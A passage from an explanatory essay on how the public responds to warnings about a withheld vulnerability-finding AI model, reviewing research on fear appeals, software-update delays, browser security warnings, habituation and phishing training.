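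Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview itself and found it a step up from earlier models. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of Linux, said that AI-written reports of flaws were obvious rubbish until "the world switched". By August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached similar abilities, though this was also a company's claim about its own model. The open-source models that Axios described in June are better evidence, because anyone can download and test them.

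EFF's best argument against OpenAI in 2019 also fails for Mythos. Holding Mythos back gave defenders such as Mozilla time to repair software like Firefox, whereas nobody could have repaired society's weakness for fake news during OpenAI's nine-month delay. Anthropic's delay couldn't last, and Just Security reported that at least one group had already obtained unauthorised access through one of the company's vendors.

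### Motive and truth

The sceptical case often confuses whether a company has a motive to call its model dangerous with whether the model is dangerous. Schneier separated the two questions. He called the announcement a PR play, but wrote in the same post that the people panicking about it were right about the problem, even if no one could predict the timing. The developer Simon Willison also separated them, according to The Decoder, saying that calling a model too dangerous was a great way to create a buzz but that he expected the caution was warranted this time.

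A company's motive for giving a warning should change how much people learn from it. If Anthropic would have called Mythos dangerous whether or not it was, the announcement is no evidence that the danger is larger or smaller, and people should go on believing what they believed before. The husband in the couple with the laptop would be wrong to dismiss the threat because Anthropic was about to sell shares.

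He would also be wrong to stop installing updates. The advice to restart the laptop was sound before Mythos existed, and it would still be sound if Anthropic had doubled every number it published. Sceptics who tell people to ignore the hype rarely add that they should still install updates.

### Who should give the warning

If people discount a company's warnings, someone else needs to give them, or the company needs to show its evidence first. Marcus argued for the first option in April, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* He praised Anthropic's restraint, but agreed with a friend that outsiders can't tell justified panic from advertising, and concluded that governments must oversee what companies release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access to a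 model. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering report, and Anthropic would not have to choose whose software came first.

Publishing the evidence before the warning is harder. Under coordinated disclosure, researchers usually keep the details of a flaw private for up to 90 days. If officials had stayed silent until the proof was public, households would have heard nothing in April, when the risk was already growing. Anthropic could have published overall figures, such as the false-alarm rate, without helping an attacker, and Schneier's site published a call for the law to require this.

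Mozilla avoided the problem because it spoke when the fixes were ready. When a browser maker says "we have fixed 271 flaws, so restart your browser today", it is reporting on its own product, and its users can act without believing anything Anthropic says about Mythos.

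## Does alarming information make people act, freeze or shrug?

Mozilla can ask Firefox users to restart their browsers without frightening them. Psychologists have argued since the early 1950s about whether frightening people first makes them more likely to act on such a request, and each of the four views of public warnings assumes an answer. If alarm alone makes people act, Anthropic helped households in April even though it gave them no instructions. If alarm makes them freeze, saying nothing would have been kinder. If people read the news, feel uneasy and carry on as before, the wording of announcements matters less than most of the debate assumes, and supporters of secure defaults are right to put their effort elsewhere.

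### What happens on average

In a typical experiment on fear appeals, researchers show one group a frightening message about, say, smoking or tooth decay, and another group a milder message or none. Then they compare what the groups think, plan or do. Single experiments often contradict each other, so researchers combine them in a meta-analysis to estimate the average effect.

Witte's theory holds that frightened people deal either with the danger or with their fear. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, which Witte published with Mike Allen in 2000, drew on more than 100 articles. The French version, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), reported the results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Stronger fear appeals went with more favourable attitudes to the advice (.14), stronger intentions to follow it (.11) and more of the recommended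 behaviour (.15). They were more strongly correlated with defensive reactions (.20), such as denying the danger or refusing to think about it. A more alarming message therefore tends to lead to both more action and more avoidance.

One result in the pooled data fits badly with Witte's own theory that alarm helps people who know what to do and makes others defensive. On that theory, the effect of a threat should depend on efficacy, but the data showed no detectable sign of this. More serious threats and higher efficacy each made messages more persuasive, and the two effects added up. Allen and Witte thought the data couldn't settle the point. But the result still affects how to read their main practical conclusion, that strong fear combined with high efficacy changes behaviour most, because that would be true even if fear also helped somewhat by itself.

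The largest analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), found that frightening messages make people more favourable, on average, to the advice they are given. It combined 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average effect (d) was 0.29, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.29 standard deviations. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. A typical person who saw the more frightening message ended up more favourable to the advice than about 61% of those who didn't. The researchers tested many conditions in which theorists had expected fear appeals to backfire, and found none in which they did so on average.

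The size of the effect varied with what the message contained, what it asked for and who read it.

| | Average effect (d) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Message with reassurance that the advice works or that the reader can follow it | 0.43 | 92 |
| Message without such reassurance | 0.21 | 154 |
| Advice to do something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Advice to do something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |
| Emphasis on how bad the harm is and how likely it is to reach the reader | 0.39 | 78 |
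| Emphasis only on how likely it is | 0.43 | 20 |
| Emphasis only on how bad it is | 0.23 | 125 |
| University students | 0.34 | 145 |
| General population | 0.14 | 45 |

Frightening messages had roughly twice the effect when they also reassured people about the remedy, which supports those who want every warning to include an action. Messages without that reassurance still helped a little, so there is also a case for warning the public when there is no action to recommend.

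The other rows are relevant to what companies should ask people to do. An alarming message should be more effective at getting people to turn on automatic updating, which they do once, than at getting them to restart a laptop every month. Tannenbaum and colleagues couldn't be sure why alarming messages worked better for one-off actions, because those experiments may have differed from the others in ways they didn't measure.

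When the researchers looked only at behaviour, messages that stressed how bad the harm was had no reliable effect unless they also covered the reader's own chance of suffering it. Anthropic's warning about "economies, public safety, and national security" and OpenAI's about hospitals and water plants were almost entirely about how bad things could get. A reader could believe both warnings and still not think of their own laptop. "Your laptop has this flaw until you restart it" is less dramatic, but it makes the owner's own risk clear.

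Companies also gain little by making their warnings more frightening. Across 21 samples in which researchers compared at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did no better than the moderate one (a difference of −0.05, effectively zero). Fear seems to help up to a point, after which more of it neither helps nor hurts. The experiments were few and their results very mixed, but they give no reason to expect that August's graver language moved anyone whom April's had not.

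The average participant in these studies was 23, and well over half the samples were made up of university students. The 0.14 for the general population is about half the overall average and barely distinguishable from zero, although the gap between students and everyone else could be due to chance. For a warning meant for people of all ages, 0.14 is probably a better guess than 0.29.

### Six studies instead of 127

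Other psychologists think that averages of this kind address the wrong question. *Threatening communication*, a 2013 re-analysis by Peters and two colleagues, included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In those, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was strong (d = 0.71). When efficacy was low, a stronger threat tended to make behaviour worse, though the effect fell just short of statistical significance. Peters concluded that communicators should use threats only when a pilot study shows that their message raises people's efficacy.

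The two teams disagree partly because they counted different experiments. Testing whether a threat works differently on people who know what to do takes four groups, combining a strong or weak threat with high or low efficacy, and most experiments don't have all four. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages that contained reassurance about the remedy with messages that didn't, but these often came from different studies, on different topics and with different people. A message can also lack such reassurance because nobody needs it, as with brushing teeth. So the 0.21 for messages without it combines readers who didn't know what to do with readers who did, and only the first group resembles someone who has just read that an AI can break into Windows.

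They also counted different results. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score, and most samples supplied only one of the three. An experiment in which students said they meant to exercise more counted alongside one in which researchers checked medical records. The team analysed behaviour separately and reached similar conclusions, but much of that behaviour was self-reported.

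Peters's strict entry rules left only six studies, so one unusual experiment can shift the whole result, and slightly different rules might have given a different answer. Tannenbaum's estimate is steadier, but what it measures is less precisely defined.

By 2018, when the two camps debated the question in print, they agreed on most of what a person writing a warning needs to know. Frightening messages do little, at best, for people who doubt they can act, unless something also raises their confidence. The camps still disagreed about whether frightening these people without raising their confidence does harm. The answer matters because in 2026 companies published alarming messages without telling people what to do.

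Peters's two figures also suggest that warnings should put more effort into explaining the remedy than into increasing alarm. Raising efficacy among people facing a strong threat had more than twice the effect of raising the threat among people who already knew the remedy. After the coverage of Mythos Preview, many readers were presumably alarmed enough but didn't know which setting to change.

### Harm that an average can hide

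An average effect of 0.29 doesn't rule out a good deal of harm. Results in Tannenbaum's analysis varied widely, and chance explains only a small part of the variation. In one study of people with bulimia, a frightening message made them less likely to seek help (−0.60) when it did nothing to raise efficacy, but had a very large benefit (1.40) when it raised efficacy. Each figure rests on 22 people, so neither is reliable by itself. In a much larger experiment with smokers, anti-smoking advertisements left intentions unchanged when efficacy was low (−0.01) and changed them a great deal when it was high (0.81).

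People's earlier experience can matter as much. In a 1974 study, a warning about a fictional drug strongly affected intentions (1.66), but warnings about marijuana had almost no effect on people who didn't use it and a slightly negative effect on people who did. A warning about a withheld AI model is like the one about the fictional drug, because the public has no experience to judge it by. A warning to restart a laptop is more like the ones about marijuana, because nearly everyone has put off restarting before without harm.

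The average can also mislead within a single experiment. Suppose 100 people read an alarming announcement. Twelve restart a laptop they would otherwise have left alone, and five who would have restarted theirs now avoid the whole subject. The researcher records a net gain of seven and correctly reports that the message didn't backfire overall. But the five are worse off, and if they are mostly the most anxious readers, the message has helped the people who needed it least.

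Some of the harm doesn't appear in the data. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted attitudes, intentions and behaviour, but not the defensive reactions that Allen and Witte had measured. A woman who restarts her laptop today and then avoids the news for a month counts as a success, even if she misses the next warning. Experiments probably also understate how many people freeze, because participants generally read to the end when the researcher is paying them or teaching their course. At home, the wife in the couple with the laptop can close the newspaper at the headline and never reach the advice.

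### Fear that goes nowhere

Freezing may still be less common than feeling afraid, accepting the argument and changing nothing. Road safety is a clear example. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 experiments with 3,044 people. The messages frightened people strongly, with a correlation of .64 between seeing a message and feeling afraid, but had no reliable effect on laboratory measures of driving. Tannenbaum and colleagues' figure for driving safety was also low, at 0.11, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

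Research on frightening vaccination messages has rarely measured whether people got vaccinated. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. In general, fear made people look for more information, recommend vaccination to others, view it more favourably and intend to get vaccinated. In the only article that measured behaviour, researchers showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without frightening content, and the two groups were equally likely to get vaccinated.

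Climate change is probably the nearest well-studied danger to a withheld AI capability, because it is also abstract, enormous and, for many people, distant. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of 11 short interventions with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The intervention that used alarming information to stir up negative emotions increased sharing of climate information the most, by about 12%. Participants could also choose to do a tedious on-screen task that paid for planting real trees. None of the interventions got people to do more of it, and several got them to do less.

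Planting a tree benefits everyone a little, whereas installing an update protects the person who does it, so people may be more willing to install an update than to plant trees. Turning on automatic updating also takes less effort than the tree task, though more than pressing a share button. Alarmed people share what alarmed them, including any instruction that comes with it, but if there is no instruction they spread only the alarm.

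### Frightening people about their own computers

Experiments on computer security come closer to the couple's decision. In *When information security depends on font size*, researchers divided 1,486 people into five groups. One group saw no warning, and the others saw warnings that varied in prominence and in how serious a threat they described. People who saw the prominent, high-threat warning were slightly more afraid, and slightly more determined to protect themselves, than people who saw the inconspicuous, low-threat one. The groups did not differ in how likely they thought they were to become victims. If Tannenbaum's results carry over, the warning most needed to change that belief.

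In an online experiment published in 2019, René van Bavel and colleagues observed the behavior of 2,024 internet users in Germany, Sweden, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. They gave some participants advice on how to reduce their risk, others a warning about what could happen if they didn't, and others both. The advice and the warning each made people behave more securely, but the advice worked significantly better, and adding the warning to it did not improve the results.

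This result partly supports each camp. The threat did help by itself, as Tannenbaum and colleagues would expect, and too few people froze to lower the average. But a company with room for only one sentence should have used it for the advice. The participants, however, were already in an experiment and read their message while using a computer. In ordinary life, an alarming headline may get people to read the advice in the first place, and an experiment that shows everyone the advice can't measure that benefit.

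### What warnings about AI have changed

In 2026 three teams tested warnings about AI itself. All three recorded what people thought, and none observed what they did afterwards.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March. Soares, the speaker, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues in his book that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, rose from 50% to 70%.

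The change in the median makes the rise look bigger than it was. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. People who had heard or read less about the subject were more likely to raise their estimate. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted.

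Even so, most readers of a company's announcement are new to the subject, and the survey suggests that an hour can change such people's beliefs. It measured only beliefs, including how confident people were and whether they thought the risk should be a global priority, not what they planned to do. Audience members could do little about human extinction at home, so the newly convinced left knowing of a grave threat but no remedy, a combination that Witte expected to lead to avoidance.

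Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, compared the effect of frightening content with that of human-like wording. They analysed answers from 815 Americans, surveyed before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. Four groups read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, half of them in human-like language, such as a reference to how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and half in mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to people's views. A fifth group of 97 read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. These readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe.

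The researchers reported Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real change than no change. For AI's effect on society the factor was about 147,000, which leaves no serious doubt. For safety testing it was about 37, which is still strong evidence, but the questions about testing differed before and after the reading, which may explain some of the shift. The results were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, even though these readers had just read about catastrophe.

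Hou and colleagues measured opinions. Of the two changes they found, the drop in confidence about testing is more worrying. People who stop believing that anyone can make AI safe have lost some response efficacy, the belief that a remedy works. If a frightening article also reduced people's confidence in updates, it would weaken the belief that a warning has to strengthen. Companies can worry less about whether to write that a model "finds" flaws or "wants" something, at least in a single announcement, though the researchers didn't rule out that human-like language has an effect over months or years.

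The third experiment, published in November, came closest to testing what people would do with a warning. Zhou and colleagues showed people cards about the risks of health chatbots. The cards lowered trust but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Cards specific to health lowered trust more than general ones, while explaining why chatbots go wrong made no significant difference to trust or confidence. No version told people what to do, so the experiment couldn't show whether advice would have helped.

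In their written comments, many participants concluded that they should be careful and check important information, but few wrote what they would check or how. Others were unconcerned. "None of these are of large concern to me personally," one wrote, adding that they did worry about other people. Someone could hold that view even after reading every announcement of 2026. The comments, like the ratings of trust and confidence, show only what people believed a few minutes after reading the cards.

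### An experiment on a real announcement

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to use a real message about a withheld model and observe what people do. They could randomly assign people to read Anthropic's April announcement as published, the announcement plus an instruction to turn on automatic updating, the instruction alone, or nothing. Some days later, they would check whether automatic updating was on by inspecting the devices rather than asking the owners.

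If Tannenbaum and colleagues are right, people who read the original announcement should be slightly more likely to have updated than people who read nothing. If Peters is right, they should be no more likely, and perhaps less. Van Bavel's result implies that the instruction alone would work as well as the instruction with the alarm, in which case companies could leave the alarm out of what they tell households. A large effect from the combined message would mean that people need to be frightened before they will follow advice.

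Researchers would need many thousands of people, because the effects are likely to be small, and they would have to count those who stopped reading as well as those who finished. Software companies are well placed to help. Microsoft, for example, can already count the laptops waiting for a restart, so it would only need to vary the message on the screen.

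## Why people delay updates and ignore security warnings

The couple with the laptop left a restart waiting for 12 days. A message might have shortened that delay if they didn't know that updates fix security flaws. But if the last update had rearranged the husband's email program and he was avoiding another, a message about AI probably wouldn't have changed his mind. People who favour protection by default suspect that most delays come from inconvenience and bad experiences, which no announcement can remove.

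Researchers have asked people why they put off updates and have recorded how people respond to on-screen warnings. The answers and the records differ in places, and the records are usually more reliable.

### Six stages of an update

In *Tales of Software Updates*, Vaniea and Rashidi (2016) asked 307 Americans, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to describe two contrasting experiences of updating software. From the 592 usable stories, they identified six stages: becoming aware of the update, deciding whether to install it, preparing for it, installing it, dealing with anything that goes wrong, and living with the result. At every stage, some people found a reason to put off the next update.

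More than half of the respondents had learned of the update from a pop-up, and some could not tell whether it was genuine. One woman declined a request she couldn't judge, and a friend later told her it was a virus. Her caution served her better than an official campaign urging people to accept every update request would have. Others noticed an update only when it interrupted them. One respondent was doing a well-paid online task when Windows restarted for an update that took about an hour. The task expired, and the respondent looked up how to turn off automatic updating.

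In their first story, most respondents had decided to install the update. Sixty-one had not, and the reason they ticked most often was satisfaction with the version they had (17). Expected disruption, distrust of the update and compatibility problems came next, with 13 each. Only two ticked lack of time. Security was a fairly minor reason for installing. Of the 242 people who had installed the update, 49 ticked that the update was related to security, while 118 ticked that they always install updates.

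Few people stop updating altogether. Respondents had done so in 25 stories, but in 88 they had only delayed or skipped an update. Some deliberately waited for other people to find the faults first, which was reasonable while attackers were also slow. Respondents who had not installed their update were more likely to have looked it up online beforehand (46.6%, compared with 32% of those who had installed it). People may look up the updates they already distrust, but what they find also puts them off. Reviewers discuss lost features, slower phones, shorter battery life and bugs, but they can't see the flaw that an update fixes.

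Preparing for an update can be a chore. One woman needed 1.6 gigabytes of free space on an 8-gigabyte phone, so she deleted some apps, then had to go downstairs to plug the phone in because the battery was too low. A man whose satellite connection limited his data went to the library to download updates.

Of those who went ahead, 45% found that installation took longer than they had expected. One golfer started an update in the car, expecting it to take a few minutes. It took more than 20, and a friend who rang to cancel their game couldn't get through. Some installers also tried to add unwanted software. Updates to Java, a program that other software relies on, tried to add a toolbar to the browser. Some respondents thought such additions were viruses, and a few people had come to fear that updates would infect their devices.

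The installer caused trouble in 58 stories, but the respondent gave up in only ten of them. Vaniea and Rashidi think their respondents persisted partly because they were more skilled with computers than the general public. One person whose antivirus update crashed the computer went back to the earlier version and had not updated the program since.

After installing an update, some people found their settings changed or their data gone. Others were pleased, usually because the update had fixed something that annoyed them. A security update that works perfectly makes no visible change, so it gives people no good experience to weigh against the bad ones.

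Vaniea and Rashidi asked people for memorable experiences, so their counts can't show how often updates go wrong. But one bad experience can stop people from updating. In an earlier study by Vaniea and two colleagues, eight of 24 iTunes users stopped updating the program after an update unexpectedly changed how it looked. The later updates they missed didn't change its appearance.

### Costs, need and risk

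*Quantifying Users' Beliefs about Software Updates* (2018) gives some idea of how common these reasons are. The researchers collected 15 complaints about updates from earlier studies and asked 200 American online workers how often each was true. They then looked statistically for answers that tended to go together and found three groups.

Complaints about inconvenience were the most common. On average, 40.5% of participants thought it "often" or "always" true that updates take a long time, require unnecessary restarts and fill up the disk. Fewer (29.2%) doubted that updates were necessary, because everything worked fine and the updates seemed unimportant. Only 7.5% saw serious risks, such as lost data or malicious software inside the update.

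An announcement about Mythos Preview mainly addresses the 29.2% who think everything works fine, by giving them a reason to believe there is a problem they can't see. It does much less for the 40.5%, who may believe the warning and still not want to lose half an hour. A writer can tell them how long the restart will take, but only the software's maker can shorten it.

The true share of people who fear updates is probably above 7.5%. The researchers left six of the 15 complaints out of the three totals because they didn't belong clearly to one group. The six included new bugs and unwanted changes to features, which both come up often in the stories that Vaniea and Rashidi collected. The researchers also put each question to about 200 people on a Google survey service, who gave broadly similar answers but worried more about unwanted extra programs, altered screens, malicious software and lost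 data.

### What experts know and others don't

In 2015 Iulia Ion and two colleagues at Google asked security experts and ordinary users for the three most important things they do to stay safe online. Installing updates was named by 35% of the experts but only 2% of the ordinary users. This gap is encouraging for people who want to warn the public, because it suggests that many people have never heard the most useful piece of advice.

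The survey may overstate the problem, because someone can install every update and still name passwords and antivirus software first when asked how they stay safe. It is also 11 years old. Records from people's computers are less ambiguous. Nappa and colleagues found that, for the median flaw, at most 14% of vulnerable computers had the fix by the time an exploit appeared.

That figure comes from years when attackers often needed weeks to develop an exploit. If it now takes hours, an even smaller share of computers will be protected on the day an exploit appears, unless devices also install fixes faster. Comparable measurements for 2026 don't seem to be public. Apple publishes the share of iPhones that run each major version of its software, but this doesn't show how quickly owners install a particular fix.

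### Asking people and checking their computers

Surveys are a poor source of evidence about updating because people often don't know what their computers are doing. *Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) compared interviews with 37 Windows 7 users to logs from their computers. Twenty-eight of them misunderstood what was happening on their own computer, so a survey that relied on their answers would have recorded many honest mistakes. More than half could not make the computer do what they intended. Their mistakes did not always make them less safe. According to Vaniea and Rashidi, the study found that automatic updates kept people's machines safer than they might otherwise have been, though the automatic restarts were unhelpful.

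In *Asking for a Friend*, Elissa Redmiles and colleagues (2018) tested on a larger scale how far surveys can be trusted. They compared records of about 518,000 real software updates with the answers of 2,092 survey participants, who saw the messages that had accompanied those updates and said how quickly they would install them. The answers mostly differed from the records in a consistent way, so a survey can still give a fair idea of which broad factors matter. The relationship broke down where participants had to notice small details of a message. Surveys are therefore least reliable for comparing two wordings of the same notice, the task for which a company or ministry drafting a warning would most like to use them.

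Tamanna, Anwar and Stephens asked 48 Windows users how likely they were to update 13 common programs (*Security implications of user non-compliance behavior to software updates*). The average answer was 2.47 out of 5. It rose to 3.69 when the researchers told participants how many flaws each program had, and to 4.08 when they added a score for the risk of not updating. Participants also said they would update sooner.

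These effects are enormous and probably overstated. The same 48 people answered the question three times, each time with more alarming information, and could easily guess how their answers were expected to change. Most had a master's degree or a doctorate. Tamanna and colleagues did not record whether anyone installed an update. Showing people a risk that grows with delay is still worth testing, provided that researchers check afterwards whether the computers were updated.

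### Warnings that people heed

Browser warnings offer much better evidence, because browsers can record what people do. Security experts' belief that the public ignores every warning came largely from laboratory studies. In one early experiment, 15 of 22 participants clicked past a warning without reading it. In a later one, more than 40% said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

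In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings on users' own computers in May and June 2013. The users had agreed to share such data. There were three types of warning. A malware warning appears when a website may infect the computer, and a phishing warning when it may be a fake. A connection warning, which specialists call an SSL warning, appears when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the real website. In each case, the user could leave or click through to the page.

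| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the malware and phishing warnings, which are almost always right because they depend on a list of dangerous sites that contains very few mistakes. Connection warnings are often false alarms, since a harmless website with badly configured security also triggers them. People seem to have learned the difference, at least roughly, and to ignore connection warnings most often.

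People also reacted to the details of a warning. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of connection warnings that appeared because the browser didn't recognise the issuer of a site's security certificate, but only 57.4% of those caused by an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because the site often worked normally the week before. A site whose certificate has an unrecognised issuer gives the same warning on every visit.

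The difference between the browsers is harder to explain. Chrome blocked some sensitive sites outright while Firefox let users choose, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between them on connection warnings. Firefox also remembered when a user chose to trust a site, while Chrome asked again each time. If someone left one suspicious site but visited another nine times, Firefox would record two warnings and one click-through, or 50%, while Chrome would record ten warnings and nine click-throughs, or 90%. Chrome's users may also have paid less attention to each warning because they saw more of them.

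Technical knowledge didn't guarantee caution. Users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no protection against fake websites. Akhawe and Felt think skilled users may be more willing to take risks, but the pattern did not hold for every warning.

A browser warning fills the screen, tells people about a danger on the page they were about to open, and makes them choose before they go on. An update's restart prompt lets people postpone the restart, and those who do see nothing bad happen. People who heed nine in ten malware warnings could therefore still put off every restart for two weeks.

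### Redesigning one warning

Google then tested how much of the difference came from the design. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tried six versions of Chrome's connection warning and recorded 130,754 appearances. Design accounted for between a third and a half of the gap between the browsers. When Chrome briefly used a version of Firefox's warning, 44% of its users heeded it, compared with about 30% in the 2013 study.

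The company then wrote a new warning, which Felt, Ainslie and colleagues described in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). The old title was "The site's security certificate is not trusted!", and the text below it needed an eleventh-grade reading level. The new title was "Your connection is not private", with one sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. A 12-year-old could read it. The button back to safety was bright blue. To continue to the site, users had to click "Advanced" and then a plain grey link.

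The researchers had hoped people would understand the new warning better, and they tested this with 7,537 answers to short surveys. People were slightly better at identifying where the threat came from, but overall they understood the new warning about as poorly as the old one. Yet when Chrome adopted it, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%, so millions more people a month turned back from connections that might not be private.

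Felt and colleagues use the term "opinionated design" for a layout that makes one choice look like the recommended one. Their team at Google followed the published advice on clear warnings and failed to make people understand, but changed people's behaviour by moving a button. This result casts doubt on the view that an informed public will protect itself.

The result is of little use for announcements, such as newspaper articles, because they have no buttons to design, but it applies directly to the restart prompt. A designer could make "Restart tonight" the large coloured choice and put the alternatives, each with a definite time, behind a smaller link. Google's figures don't guarantee a gain of 25 points, because people give up more when they restart a computer than when they leave a web page, but they make the design seem worth testing.

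### Habituation

People pay less attention to a warning they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further with each repetition.

In Vance, Jenkins and colleagues' *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), the same research group followed people for longer. Over a five-day working week, participants' attention to warnings declined each day and recovered only partly overnight. In a later field experiment, participants had to choose, install and evaluate three Android apps a day on their own phones for 15 days. Each time, a warning listed the permissions the app requested, some of them alarming, such as recording from the microphone at any time. Anyone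 who installed an app with alarming permissions had ignored the warning.

Changing a warning's appearance helped people keep heeding it in a 15-day study. One group saw the same warning every time. Another saw warnings that varied, with a red background, an added symbol, or an animation that made the box jiggle or grow. By the end, people who saw the varied warnings heeded them 76% of the time, against 55% for those who saw identical ones, according to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018).

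Other experiments suggest that people notice little in a message they have already seen many times. In one that Vance and colleagues describe, participants clicked through the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed at once when its contents changed. If a restart prompt reads exactly as it did last month except for a line about an urgent flaw, few people will probably notice that line.

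Dismissing ordinary notifications also teaches people to ignore security warnings. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two in the field and one with a brain scanner, on security warnings that resemble ordinary notifications. People who have grown used to dismissing messages about sales and software tips start to dismiss a security warning they have never seen before, even if they could tell the two apart when asked. The effect weakens when the security warning looks different or requires a different action. A Windows security notice that slides into the corner of the screen exactly as an advertisement for cloud storage does is therefore especially likely to be ignored.

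Varying the warnings makes fakes harder to spot, a drawback that the experiments didn't measure. Criminals imitate update notices, and the easiest defence for a cautious person is to know what the real one looks like, which is difficult if it keeps changing. It might be better to vary the message but always send people to the same place in the settings to act on it. Nobody knows whether varied warnings would still work after a year, when people have grown used to the variety.

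### Training hospital staff

Most large employers now train staff to recognise phishing emails. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested such training at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months, the hospital sent ten kinds of fake phishing email to more than 19,500 employees. When employees in the training groups clicked on the link, a web page explained the mistake and how to avoid it. Employees in the control group saw only an ordinary error page.

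At one hospital, training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The hospital also required every employee to take a general security course each year, and those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it much earlier.

The choice of email made a far larger difference. Only 1% or 2% of staff clicked on the dullest fake emails, while more than 30% clicked on the most tempting. Over the eight months, more than half of the employees clicked at least once. In any given month, the vast majority of staff avoided the link and so received no lesson, but avoiding one email did not strongly predict that they would avoid the next. When staff did land on the training page, more than half of their visits lasted ten seconds or less, and they formally completed the training in fewer than a quarter of visits.

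Employees who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later fake phishing email. Ho and colleagues don't know whether the exercise caused this, because people who finish such exercises may be more careful to begin with. Static training pages didn't help even the employees who finished reading them. The more often employees finished one, the more likely they were to fall for a later fake.

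A public campaign starts from a weaker position than the hospital did, because it cannot require pensioners to attend a course or record which newspaper readers skip its advice. But the hospital set its staff an unusually hard task. They had to spot a lie on any day, in the middle of other work, at a moment the liar chose. Turning on automatic updating is a single decision that people can make when it suits them. The hospital's results are therefore discouraging for warnings about fraud, but much less so for warnings about updates.

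### Reminders, promises and friends

A reminder may work as well as training. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniele Lain's team in which some employees received training and others only an email warning of consequences if they fell for further tests. The trained employees did no better. An earlier study by the team followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training left them slightly more likely to click. A reminder also costs far less than training, and it can arrive when the person is able to act on it.

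In *A Promise Is A Promise*, Alisa Frik and colleagues (2019) ran two online experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. They offered people who were about to postpone a security task either a reminder or the chance to commit to a time. Both increased the number who intended to install updates and turn on a second login step, but neither increased the number who intended to set up automatic backups. The experiments measured only intentions, which people can easily fail to act on when they are busy. The researchers also suspected that the choice of times was too rigid. People may find "Sunday after lunch" more suitable than "in one hour" or "tomorrow".

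Friends influence whether people look at security features. In 2014 Sauvik Das and colleagues published an experiment in which 50,000 Facebook users saw an announcement about the site's security features. Some versions mentioned that the reader's friends used these features, and one didn't. The most effective version simply gave the number of friends who used them, and it led 37% more people to explore the features than the plain announcement did. People who explored the features were equally likely to turn them on whichever of these two announcements they had seen. A public agency can't count a reader's friends, but it could borrow the idea by asking people to check one relative's phone after updating their own.

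Separating security fixes from other changes should also help, since so many people complain about altered screens and missing features. The professional administrators whom Tiefenau and colleagues interviewed also complained that software makers often combine the two. This makes the files very large and forces administrators to weigh an urgent fix against the risk that a new feature will break something else. Several administrators tested each update on spare machines before installing it on their colleagues' computers, a precaution most households can't take.

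Nobody seems to have measured how many more people would install updates if they contained only fixes. Apple began sending small, separate security fixes to iPhones in 2023, and withdrew one that July because some websites no longer displayed properly. Small fixes can also break things, but they are quicker to install and easier to remove.

Wording matters less than any of this, though short, concrete instructions work better than vague ones. Felt and colleagues cite research on product labels in which people were more likely to follow "open a window" than "use in a well-ventilated room". By the same reasoning, "Restart tonight. It takes about five minutes" should work better than "Important updates are pending".

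### More updates in 2026

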